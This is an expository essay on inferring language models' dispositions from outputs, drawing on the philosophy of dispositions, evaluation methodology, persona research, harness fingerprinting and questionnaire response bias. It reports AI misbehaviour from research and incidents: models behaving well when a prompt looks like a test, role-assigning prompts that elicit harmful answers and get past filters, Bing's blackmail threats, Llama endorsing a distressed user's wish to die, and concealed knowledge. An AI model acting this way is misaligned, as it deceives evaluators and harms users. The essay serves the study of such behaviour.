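# Inferring a language model's dispositions from its outputs, documents and code

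## Dispositions, and how they differ from single outputs

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then adjust it so that it can answer questions, write essays and code, and carry out tasks on a computer when other software gives it tools. The people who build, regulate and use a model need to know more than what it wrote on one occasion. They also need to know what it would do in situations it hasn't yet faced, such as whether it would agree with a mistaken user to please them or delete files without permission.

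A tendency of this sort is a disposition, a stable feature of a system defined by what the system would do under given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. Observers cannot see a disposition directly, so they have to infer it from questionnaire answers, choices, prose, reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working towards an answer), logs of its tool use, and code.

A manifestation is a single output or action in which a disposition shows itself. A screenshot of a chatbot threatening a user records a manifestation, but it doesn't show which disposition is involved. The chatbot might consistently tend to threaten people who annoy it, the threat might be a one-in-ten-thousand accident, or the chatbot might have been obeying an earlier instruction, cropped from the picture, to play a villain.

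### How an output arises

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets, turn the text so far into a score for every possible next token. Software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random, adds it to the text and starts again. If z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature, the probability of token i is

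p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a model can answer only "Yes" or "No", and "Yes" scores one point higher. At temperature T = 1 the model answers "Yes" 73% of the time, and at T = 0.5 it does so 88% of the time. At T = 0 the software always picks "Yes". So a questionnaire that includes the question once, at T = 1, has a 27% chance of recording the less likely answer as the model's opinion.

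The weights get their values in two phases. The model first learns to predict text of every kind. Then, in post-training, developers adjust the same weights with sample answers and rewards until the model presents itself as a helpful assistant and declines certain requests. Whoever deploys the model usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. The context is everything the model receives as input at a given moment, including the system prompt, the conversation so far, documents, and tool results. Changing any part of it can shift the probabilities.

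Researchers also have to decide whether each output counts as, for instance, a threat. For thousands of outputs, they often use a judge model, a second language model that classifies or scores the first one's text, and its errors affect the measured rate. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, and the judge flags 90% of those runs but also 2% of the rest, the measured rate will be 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the flagged runs will be false alarms.

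### The fragile glass

Philosophers worked out most of the difficulties with dispositions using examples such as glasses, poisons and electric wires. A glass that sits in a cupboard for fifty years without breaking is still fragile. The simplest explanation is that it would break if something struck it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), this "simple conditional analysis" holds that a thing is disposed to do B in conditions C if and only if it would do B if C held. Ryle, Goodman and Quine all endorsed it.

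Everyday words for dispositions leave out the conditions (C) and often leave the behaviour (B) vague. For example, it is unclear whether a glass that splits cleanly in two when twisted counts as fragile. The philosopher David Lewis would first turn the everyday word into an explicit pairing of conditions and behaviour, and only then ask what it takes for a thing to have that disposition. "Sycophantic" needs the same treatment. One researcher may define it as "endorses a false sum when the user claims to be a mathematician" and another as "praises a bad poem when the user wrote it", so their results can disagree without either of them having made a mistake.

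Even with C and B spelled out, the analysis fails when something stops C from leading to B. Johnston (1992), in *How To Speak of the Colors*, imagined a glass cup with packing inside it. When a hammer hits the cup, a few bonds break, but the packing stops the cup from deforming, so it doesn't shatter. The cup is still fragile, but the packing masks its fragility. Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, makes the same point with a poison, which remains just as deadly even if its victim has also taken the antidote.

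*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model behind filters to a glass in a protective box. The model may be able to generate harmful content even if the filtered product never shows any, just as the glass can still break if the box is shaken hard enough. A request in a code that the filters cannot decode, for example, might get harmful content past them.

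C. B. Martin described a stranger kind of interference, in which testing for a disposition removes it. His "electro-fink" is a device attached to a live wire that cuts the current as soon as a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live, meaning disposed to conduct when touched, yet it would not conduct if touched. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) makes the example less fanciful by pointing out that a fast circuit-breaker does nearly the same thing. Unlike the packed cup, which stays fragile throughout the blow, the finkish wire stops being live at the moment of the test.

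For a language model, the clearest example of a fink is hypothetical. Suppose a product sends ordinary messages to one model but hands the conversation to a second, more cautious model as soon as a message mentions explosives. The first model would explain how to build a bomb if it stayed in place to answer, but asking for the explanation causes the system to replace it. In ordinary use, a prompt does not alter a model's weights, so the fink has to be in the larger system.

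Johnston also describes a shy chameleon that is green in the dark but blushes red when it senses that someone is about to look at it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, can have a similar effect. If a model behaves well because the prompt looks like a test, testers see only the behavior that testing triggers. However, the chameleon's skin changes while the model's weights stay the same, so one could equally say that the model has a single, unchanging disposition to behave well in contexts that look like tests and differently in other contexts. Bird concedes that even people's dispositions can be hard to classify. An irascible man who takes a fast-acting calming drug at the first provocation has a finkish temper, but if he bites his tongue instead, his temper is merely masked.

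Interference can also produce the behaviour without the disposition. In an example from Lewis, a man who hates styrofoam tears apart any styrofoam dish he hears being struck, so the dish breaks when struck even though it is not fragile. Similarly, a chatbot's reply can be abusive because its search tool pasted in an abusive web page, even if the chatbot has no disposition to write abuse.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Choi and Gundersen don't think these cases refute the conditional analysis. They say the packed cup is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. This looks like good advice for practical work, since an evaluator can treat "gives the instructions when asked" with the filter on and with the filter off as separate claims and test both. Bird objects that nobody can list every possible antidote in advance, and that a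 blanket clause excluding all of them makes some explanations fail. If a man who has taken an antidote to arsenic dies of a cobra bite, we explain his death by saying that the venom is poisonous. If "poisonous" meant "disposed to kill in the absence of any antidote to any poison", it could not explain his death, because an antidote was present. An evaluator can likewise name the filters she knows of, but not the ones that somebody will add next year.

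Lewis had a different reason for holding that a packed or protected thing keeps its disposition. He imagined two glasses from the same production line that are exact duplicates, with a sorcerer watching over one of them, ready to cast a protective spell if anything strikes it. He held that the glasses are disposed alike because they are alike in themselves. Two copies of one set of weights are also alike in themselves, even if only one is behind a filter. But safety training changes the weights. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird argue about human rule-following that an agent's contrary tendencies cannot count as mere masks over a simpler disposition when some of them are relatively permanent and internal to the agent. If that carries over to models, refusing is part of what a model trained to refuse is disposed to do, rather than a mask over a willingness to comply.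 How little retraining would undo the refusal is a separate question, about a different C.

### Scores over many situations

A language model's outputs are sampled at random, so it does B in conditions C with some probability, and the conditions vary without end. Saying that the model "would" do B, as we say that a glass would break if struck, is therefore too coarse. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) made an early attempt at a definition that accounts for both the randomness and the range of conditions. It takes a behaviourist approach, defining traits by inputs and outputs rather than internal states. An evaluator draws contexts from some distribution, collects the model's responses, and applies a measure that turns the whole collection of context-response pairs into a score, which is the trait. The model has the trait consistently to the extent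 that scores from repeated samples have a low mean squared deviation from it.

In one experiment, several models answered 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether sexual relations should only take place between men and women. The score was the percentage of anti-LGBTQ answers, and the sampling was repeated 100 times. GPT-4 had the lowest scores and a narrower spread than GPT-3. The same researchers define intention in a similar way. A model intends an outcome if it changes its response once the context guarantees that the outcome will happen anyway. For example, a user reports a heart attack and the model tells him to call an ambulance. If he adds that one is already on its way and the model now suggests aspirin, it intended him to call. This definition makes intention a disposition, because it depends on what the model would do under a condition that may never arise.

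Ward and colleagues also measured how traits change within a conversation. They filled the context with ten question-answer pairs of varying truthfulness, then measured the truthfulness of the next answers. When the earlier answers were mostly false, GPT-4's mean truthfulness hardly changed, but its scores varied much more, an effect the mean alone would have hidden. Much longer runs of false answers did lower its truthfulness. Ward and colleagues warn that their multiple-choice questions give a narrow view, and that they tested GPT-4 on some questions it had written itself.

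An average can also hide how misbehavior is distributed across settings. Suppose Model A misbehaves in 10% of runs in each of ten settings, while Model B never misbehaves in the first nine and always does in the tenth. If the settings are weighted equally, both models misbehave in 10% of runs overall. The spread of scores doesn't distinguish them either, at least if the evaluator draws a fresh setting at random for each run. Every run then has a one-in-ten chance of going wrong for either model, so the number of bad runs follows the same binomial distribution for both. A plain percentage leaves out which context produced which response, but Ward and colleagues' framework allows for a measure that takes this into account.

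The difference matters when the mix of settings changes. If half of real use falls in the tenth setting, A still misbehaves 10% of the time, but B misbehaves 50% of the time. If only one use in a thousand falls there, A stays at 10% and B drops to 0.1%. The difference also affects testing. A tester who picks one of the first nine settings and runs it twenty times has an 88% chance of catching A at least once and no chance of catching B. Someone who finds out what distinguishes the tenth setting may be able to keep B out of it, but avoiding that setting would not lower A's rate.

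### Behaviour as a function of context

What separates A from B is the way the probability of misbehaviour depends on the setting. Voudouris and colleagues make that dependence the thing to measure. They write it as

p(v | π, θ)

where v is the behaviour, π stands for the properties of the context that might influence it, and θ for the properties of the system. The evaluator holds the system fixed, varies π, and records how the probability of v changes. For A the result is a flat line at 0.1, and for B it is zero with a single jump to one. Nobody has to know how the weights bring this about. It is enough to show that the context makes the difference, much as one can find the force at which a glass breaks without a theory of its molecules.

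The distinction between capability and propensity depends on which parts of π matter. A capability is a disposition to succeed that varies with the difficulty of the task, such as the number of digits in a sum or the number of steps in a chain of software exploits. A propensity is a disposition to attempt or choose something that varies with incentives and cues in the situation, such as whether the user offers a moral justification or whether there are signs of monitoring. If a model never produces a working cyberattack, it may be unable to or disinclined to, and we can't tell which from the absence of attacks alone. Making the task easier with the same incentives helps test whether the model is unable, while changing the stated purpose of the same task helps test whether it is disinclined. Voudouris and colleagues add that π may include factors outside these two groups, such as time to deliberate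 or access to tools, which may matter in other ways.

The curves can also differ in shape. More capability increases success or leaves it unchanged, but *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) stresses that a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. For example, an agent with too little caution deletes the wrong folder, and one with too much asks for confirmation at every click. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a model in which each test item has an interval of suitable propensity levels. If nothing else matters for the item, a system should succeed when its level is inside the interval and fail otherwise.

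Voudouris and colleagues ask for four steps:

1. Define the subject of measurement: the bare model, the model with its system prompt and filters, or the whole product. (Their filter example shows how much hangs on this.)
2. State a hypothesis about which features of the context influence the behaviour.
3. Turn those features into scales, and place the test items on them before running the system, without reference to how it performs.
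4. Vary the features systematically, with repeated runs, and map the probability of the behaviour against them.

For arithmetic, the features might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. One possible summary is the highest number of steps at which the system still nearly always succeeds. Their illustration of a propensity is less consistent. Although they insist on stating what a measurement is about, they introduce this one as honesty under pressure and then propose to count how often a system gives out disallowed procedural advice. These are different dispositions, because a system can refuse such advice dishonestly or give it honestly.

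The fourth step is meant to cover contexts that evaluators cannot ethically test, such as having a model design a virus to see whether it succeeds. Voudouris and colleagues propose measuring the model on harmless tasks that share the relevant structure with the dangerous one and extrapolating from the results, much as engineers estimate the tensile strength of steel without pulling every beam apart. They admit that finding features common to both kinds of task is the main scientific challenge.

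### What averages and fitted difficulties leave out

Most published evaluations do none of this. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, and its result is usually the share that the system gets right. Voudouris and colleagues imagine a model that scores 62.5% on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems. To show what is wrong with calling this score the model's mathematical ability, they compare it to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea with eight indicators. They dip in a piece of chocolate, two people's hands and several marked tubes of unknown liquid, then record whether the chocolate melts, whether each person flinches and whether each liquid passes its mark. Five of the eight indicators respond, so the temperature of the tea is 62.5%. This figure rises with heat, but it depends on which indicators happened to be available, and it is no guide to anything hotter than the things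 they tried.

They make a similar criticism of red-teaming, in which people or programs search for prompts that make a system misbehave. Red-teaming samples a small region of contexts, chosen because it looked promising, so it can prove that a behaviour is possible but doesn't show how close the system is to it in other contexts. In the example above, a successful red team would find model B's tenth setting and report a 100% success rate. That result would be true and useful, but it would give no information about the other nine settings.

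Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, looks like a way out, because it gives each item its own difficulty. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability that system j succeeds on item i is

exp(θ_j − b_i) / (1 + exp(θ_j − b_i))

with θ_j for the system's ability and b_i for the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of success is one half. A computer estimates all the θs and bs together from a table of which systems passed which items. Voudouris and colleagues object that a high b then means only that many systems failed the item. Two items can share a difficulty for unrelated reasons, one because it needs a long proof and the other because its wording is confusing, and nothing in the model explains how to write a third item equally hard. They also object that the estimates shift when somebody adds or removes other systems,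 although one system's capability cannot depend on its neighbours.

This last complaint is somewhat too strong. If the Rasch model is exactly right, the gap in log-odds between two systems is θ_j − θ_k on every item, whichever other systems took the test, and only the zero of the scale is arbitrary. But the model may be wrong, for example because one family of systems does well on long proofs and badly on confusing wording, while another does the reverse. The single difficulty assigned to each item is then a compromise that depends on the mix of systems tested. Voudouris and colleagues object only to "data-driven" uses. They don't object to the same equations where psychologists can predict from a theory of working memory which items will be harder.

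### How much theory measurement needs

Evaluators can propose a causal hypothesis without having a finished theory. Voudouris and colleagues say that the field does not yet know what makes a mathematical problem hard for a language model or which cues most strongly bring out deception. Early makers of thermometers held false theories of heat and still made progress, because they stated their assumptions and could correct them. Voudouris and colleagues would even accept expert ratings of difficulty, provided that the ratings come before the test and do not depend on its results.

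A low-effort version of this is already in use. As *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* points out, a language model can read a written rubric and rate an item's difficulty from the item alone, without a table of other systems' failures. This avoids the circularity of defining hard items as the ones systems fail. The ratings may be wrong for the system under test, which might fail because of something no rubric mentions. In that case, its success rate will not fall as rated difficulty rises, and the evaluator will see that the scale has failed. A benchmark average would not show this. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* proposes to do the same for tendencies, using one general set of propensities instead of a new one for each problem, so that profiles of different systems can be compared.

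Whether it matters that a bot resembles model A or model B depends on the question. A company that wants to know how often its customer-service bot will insult people next month can count the insults in a fair random sample of last month's conversations. If the bot, the users and the topics stay the same, that average is the right answer for either model. If the company gives the bot a new tool or opens it to a different public, the old average still holds for A but may be badly wrong for B. The company then needs a hypothesis about what was special in the tenth setting, which may have differed from the others in five ways. Finding out which difference caused the behavior takes experiments that vary the five separately.

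## The weights, the assistant character and the deployed product

Voudouris and colleagues' first step is to define the subject of measurement. This takes some care because people use "the model" to mean several things. It can mean the trained weights, which can be used in dozens of products. It can also mean the assistant character, the persona that training leads a model to present by default, usually a polite and helpful AI. A prompt can assign another character, such as a pirate or a sales agent called Max. Finally, it can mean the deployed product that customers use, which combines the weights with a system prompt, filters and often a harness, software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and lets it act as an agent.

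An output rarely shows whether the weights, the assistant character or the deployed product is responsible for it. For a short time, xAI's chatbot Grok sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments. Anthropic's article *Persona vectors* treats the episode as a change of personality, but someone who saw only the comments could not have told whether xAI had changed the model's weights or only the instructions given to it.

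### A villain's speech

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a speech in which a villain explains why he will poison a city's water, and the chatbot writes a chilling one. The villain is ruthless and will probably stay ruthless if the user asks for the next scene. The assistant character is evidently willing to help with dark fiction, but nothing in the speech suggests that it wants anyone poisoned. The weights can produce persuasive malice and have some probability of doing so after a request like this. The product's filters let such a speech through.

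Different changes to the story would affect different conclusions. If the user had asked for a cake recipe and received the same speech, the assistant character would look far worse, but the conclusion about the filters would stay the same. If the speech had contained working instructions for making the poison, the public would hardly care that a fictional character had recited them. If the chatbot had refused, an outsider could not tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter.

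### The role-play argument

One might go further and say that every output is like the villain's speech:

1. A model produces whatever character the context calls for.
2. Contexts can call for almost any character.
3. Therefore no output shows what the model itself is disposed to do.

The argument draws on *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) and its account of base models, which have not gone through post-training. A developer can turn a base model into a chatbot by starting the conversation with a short script that describes a helpful assistant and includes some sample dialogue. The model continues the script as such an assistant plausibly would. But the description is brief, and the conversation soon adds to it or overwrites it, so a user can lead the model into playing a quite different character, deliberately or not.

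The second premise rests on the training text, which is full of novels, screenplays and interviews. Rejected lovers and rogue AIs are stock characters in this text. Shanahan and colleagues use this to explain why Microsoft's Bing chatbot professed love to users and threatened them with blackmail in early 2023. They argue that a user who provokes such behaviour has not exposed a hidden agent with its own plans, because there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM".

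They compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a part. A chatbot asked to think of an object for a game of twenty questions doesn't settle on one. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. They say the model likewise never commits to one character, only to a range of characters that fit the conversation so far.

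The conclusion in step 3 is stronger than anything Shanahan and colleagues need, and their own advice counts against it. They explain how to use sampling to distinguish several kinds of falsehood. Regenerating an answer produces many different answers if the model is making something up, but the same wrong answer if the weights encode a mistake. A model playing a dishonest car dealer may also repeat itself, but it will hide the car's age from a buyer who doesn't know the age and the mileage from a buyer who doesn't know the mileage. One person can detect this by posing as both buyers. In each case, we infer from outputs what the system would do under other conditions, which is all that a disposition requires.

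The argument also fails because a context rarely determines a single character. "Who are you?" could be the first message to a novelist, a ghost or a customer-service bot, so the model's weights must determine which one answers. A model's default character is therefore a disposition of its weights, and so is how easily an instruction can replace that character. If the same instruction to play a criminal works nine times out of ten with one model and one time out of ten with another, the difference must come from the models.

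If a model makes a threat while playing a villain, that is good evidence of how it behaves when asked to play villains, but poor evidence of how it behaves otherwise. Calling the threat role-play doesn't make it harmless. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a user who is tricked into sending real money to a real bank account will get little comfort from learning that the agent was only playing a swindler.

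### How training selects a character

Shanahan and colleagues limited their account to base models and thought that post-training might break down the distinction between the model and its characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that the distinction mostly survives. In their account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example acts as evidence about who the assistant is, so the model becomes more like a character who would give that answer to that question.

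This explains why models trained to write insecure code for simple programming tasks went on to express wishes to harm people. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into a customer's code is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious assistant more probable. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the same answers were evidence of obedience, and the models did not become broadly malicious.

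Marks and colleagues set out a range of views on whether the assistant character accounts for everything the product does. At one end, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the assistant as a mask. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the assistant and has no goals of its own. In between, a simple mechanism they call a router chooses which character to run. They say they don't know which view is right.

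Their router example is a hard case. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob isn't lying when he says he doesn't know, but the product still conceals knowledge contained in its weights. An auditor who examined only whether the characters were honest would miss this.

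Marks and colleagues also looked for the assistant's tendencies in text written as the user. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who would flip a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant working out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, the model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. Its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

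A user reporting a fair coin should show no such bias, so this is evidence against the first premise of the role-play argument, at least for a model after post-training. It doesn't decide between the views above, because the weights may have preferences that match the assistant's, or the assistant's traits may appear in every character the model writes. The assistant may also not appear at all if the prompt lacks the formatting that marks a conversation. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without that formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the request as part of a programming notebook and continued the file.

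### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three models with public weights. They used 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model sorted the answers by how fully they expressed the role, and the researchers discarded those that didn't express it. They then averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, over the remaining answers. This gave each role a position in a space of possible characters. The models also answered the questions in their default character.

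The direction along which the roles differed most was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between any two. Bards and ghosts lay towards one end, and reviewers and consultants towards the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 spanning all the roles, the default assistant was only 0.03 from the reviewers' end. It was somewhere in the middle on the other main directions. Lu and colleagues define the assistant axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the fully played roles.

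They added or subtracted the axis while the models were writing, to check that it affects behaviour. Qwen, with a prompt telling it to be an economist, would normally say that Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from the assistant end of the axis, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Of the three models, Llama adopted new identities most readily, Qwen tended to invent human lives, and Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman identities. These differences are what one would expect if how easily a model drops the assistant character depends on its weights.

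Lu and colleagues also tried 1,100 prompts that assigned a character likely to go along with a harmful request. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these prompts, compared with between 0.5% and 4.5% when they received the harmful question without the character. The low rate describes the default character, and the gap shows how weakly training holds the models to it. Pushing the models towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers substantially, often because the model engaged with the question but redirected it towards something harmless.

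The axis seems to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues applied it to base models and had them complete phrases like "My job is to", the completions more often described helpful professions such as therapist or consultant. This fits the idea that post-training builds on characters the model had already learned.

### What moves a model away from its default

Lu and colleagues next had other language models play users in long conversations, running 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The three models being tested stayed near the assistant end of the axis when the simulated users wanted help with code or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models near the assistant end. They tended to move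 away when users disclosed distress, pressed them to reflect on their own workings, demanded to know what their experience was like, or asked for a particular literary voice. In one conversation with a distressed user, Llama began cautiously, later claimed a special bond, and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

Lu and colleagues call this "persona drift", but their regression suggests a less gradual process than the name implies. The meaning of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it moved from the previous reply. They conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message, not on its previous position. The regression used only that message, so it doesn't show how much earlier turns would add, and users choose their messages partly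 in response to what the model has just written. If their conclusion holds, much of the drift comes from changes in the context while the model's disposition stays the same.

Movement back toward the assistant character supports this. One user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information and got unethical answers. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader might do research, and Qwen's position gradually returned to the assistant's range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns, although nobody had told it to drop the role.

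How far a model has moved from its default assistant character is a rough guide to how often it will give harmful answers. Lu and colleagues opened 2,750 conversations in various roles and followed each with harmful questions. Harmful answers were very rare when the opening reply was close to the assistant end of the scale and became more frequent further away, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the demon role produced more harmful answers than the angel role, though both are about equally far from the assistant end.

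The researchers then tried to hold the models in place by "activation capping". If h is the activation at some layer, v the assistant axis and τ a chosen minimum, they replace h by

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h lies towards the assistant end. If it is already above τ, nothing changes. If it is below, the formula raises it to τ. With the best settings, capping Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to the role-assigning prompts by nearly 60% without reducing scores on four tests of ability. A company could therefore sell two products with the same weights, one capped and one not, that behave quite differently with a distressed user.

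None of the three models was a frontier model or had been trained in extended reasoning. The users were simulated, so it remains unknown how often real conversations cause such drift.

### One model in several harnesses

With coding agents, the harness has a larger effect on the product's behaviour because it determines which tools the model has, what the model sees and when the model must stop. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked whether one can still recognise the model from how the agent works, because a provider might secretly replace the model it advertises with another.

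They devised three small programming tasks, each in two versions. The first shows whether the agent checks its own repair, with and without an instruction to run the tests. In the second, the first test run either works normally or fails with a temporary error. In the third, the user's specification either agrees or conflicts with an outdated test. Running all six versions once produces a fingerprint of 272 measurements, covering, for example, the order in which the agent reads, edits and tests. Some differences between models are easy to see. In the same simple repair, DeepSeek V4-Pro inspected the file, edited it and replied, while Kimi K2.7 reread the file after editing and MiniMax M3 ran the tests.

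Wang and colleagues developed the method on two harnesses, OpenCode and OpenHands, then applied it to a third, mini-swe-agent, without retuning. It identified the correct model out of 24 candidates 91.4% of the time under OpenCode, 98.9% under OpenHands and 96.3% under mini-swe-agent. Guessing would succeed about 4% of the time. Balanced accuracy fell to about 80% when some models were missing from the reference library and the method also had to classify them as unknown.

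Wang and colleagues collected separate reference runs for each harness and compared new runs only with those, so their results don't show that identification transfers from one harness to another. They didn't test whether a fingerprint from OpenCode would identify the same model under OpenHands. For the third harness, they reused the list of measurements and the classifier's settings, but not the descriptions of the individual models.

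A habit can help to distinguish models under two harnesses even if each model's habit changes between them. Suppose model X always reruns the tests under one harness and never under another, while model Y does the opposite. An observer could tell them apart perfectly within either harness, but she would get every case wrong if she applied what she learned under the first harness to the second. Ten groups of measurements, including the choice of commands and the step from editing to testing, were highly informative under both OpenCode and OpenHands. That makes some transfer plausible, but it doesn't show that each model kept the same habits.

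When models run in the same harness, differences in their behavior must come from the models or from the settings and instructions their providers attach. So the model contributes to the agent's behavior. But until someone runs the reference models in another harness, it is safest to attribute a habit seen in only one harness to the combination of model and harness.

Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, did compare one model under two harnesses. She measured how differently two agents distribute their actions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

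JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where p and q are the proportions of each action and H is entropy, a measure of how varied the actions are. The result is 0 for identical proportions and 1 for agents with no actions in common. The same model under two harnesses scored 0.533, about as much as different generations of one model family (0.518). A model trained on another model's recorded runs differed from its teacher by only 0.250.

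This comparison, in which the harness appears to matter as much as a new generation of model, is an extreme case. The model was Claude 3.5, and one of the two harnesses, Agentless, is nearly a fixed pipeline that took 13 steps on every task. Much of the 0.533 probably reflects whether the model or the software chooses the steps.

Success rates are even less useful for telling how much of a system's conduct comes from the model and how much from the harness. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that switching GPT-4o to another harness changed its score by 0.267, but that is a difference of only four tasks out of 15, each attempted once. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks and reports that the task accounted for 32% of the variance in success, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. Yet Kimi K3 used twice as many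 tokens per solved task under mini-swe-agent as under a harness called Pi, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number under all three. A harness can therefore change how one model works but not another, even when it has almost no effect on success.

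## What a model says about itself

Asking a model about its habits is much quicker than working them out from its tool use, which takes many runs. Psychologists give people inventories of short statements, such as "I worry about things", to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Many researchers now give the same inventories to language models and publish the scores as personality profiles. The most common inventories cover the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, a tendency to worry).

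Each answer is a self-report, a model's own statement of what it is like or would do. Suppose a model's answers give it 4.2 out of 5 for agreeableness. The model may have the trait, meaning it is disposed to be considerate and cooperative in many situations. It may have a response bias, a tendency to answer in one direction or choose one labelled option whatever the question says, in which case it would have agreed with almost anything. Or it may have a learned self-description, in which case it learned in training that AI assistants call themselves considerate and would call itself considerate whether or not it was.

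With a well-designed questionnaire, researchers can use simple arithmetic to separate response bias from other influences on a model's answers. A trait and a learned self-description both produce answers that fit the content of the items, so no questionnaire can separate those two. To do that, researchers have to look at what the model does.

### Forward and reverse items

Agreeing with "I worry about things" raises a respondent's neuroticism score, so the item is forward-keyed, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers the score, so that item is reverse-keyed. A worrier should agree with the first and disagree with the second. A respondent who agrees with both is probably not responding to the items' content.

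Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turn this idea into an equation:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is a respondent's answer to one item, and m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a five-point scale). The key, k, is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. The respondent's trait level, θ, is on the same scale as the answers. The response bias, b, is positive for someone who leans towards agreeing and negative for someone who leans towards disagreeing. The noise, ε, is everything else that affects the answer. A high θ raises answers to forward items and lowers answers to reverse items, while b shifts both in the same direction.

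Over many items the noise roughly cancels. The mean answer to forward items is then F = θ + b, and the mean answer to reverse items is R = 2m − θ + b. Solving for the two unknowns gives

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model's forward items average 4.2 and its reverse items 3.8. Its trait estimate is 3 + 0.4/2 = 3.2, barely above the midpoint, and its bias towards agreement is 8.0/2 − 3 = 1.0. A scale with only forward items would give a score of 4.2, while one with only reverse items would give 2.2 after the usual flip for scoring (6 − 3.8). A researcher could therefore make the same model look highly neurotic or unusually calm by choosing which items to include.

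The same method works for choices. If a researcher offers a model pairs of lotteries and always labels the risky one B, the researcher can't tell whether the model prefers risk or the letter B. Labelling the risky lottery A in half the pairs distinguishes the two preferences.

### How much of the difference between models is bias

Meyer and colleagues tested 56 post-trained models, 46 with public weights and 10 proprietary, and treated each as a single respondent in its default state. They used 29 instruments, meaning scales or tasks that each measure one thing. Five were the Big Five scales of a 300-item inventory, and the other 24 measured attitudes to risk with questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. They also had answers from 20,993 people for the Big Five scales and from 1,507 other people for the risk instruments. They gave the models each item in a fresh conversation,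 at temperature zero.

Meyer and colleagues correlated F with R to test whether respondents differ mainly in the trait or in bias. The correlation ρ is negative if they differ mainly in the trait, because respondents with high forward means then have low reverse means, and positive if they differ mainly in bias, which moves both means in the same direction. When noise is negligible, the share of the differences that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, so bias accounts for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of the differences between models. Across all five traits, bias accounts for 9–16% of the differences between people and 81–90% of those between models.

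Five models gave the same number in reply to every item. Excluding them lowered the correlations, but all stayed positive, between 0.55 and 0.74. Trouble with negatives doesn't seem to explain the correlations either. Many reverse items contain a "not", but dropping those items from the Big Five scales hardly changed the correlations.

Cronbach's alpha, a common check on questionnaires, would have missed the problem. It measures how closely the items of a scale rise and fall together, and values near 1 suggest that the items measure one thing. On scales with few or no reverse items, the models' alphas were 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments the agreement between items fell to about zero, and on one behavioural task alpha was −0.52. Across the 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse items correlated at −0.95 with the models' apparent consistency, against −0.41 for people. Choice tasks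 did no better than questionnaires, and the models' bias was larger on the risk instruments than on the personality items. Researchers who use choice tasks because they distrust self-reports therefore still need to balance the options.

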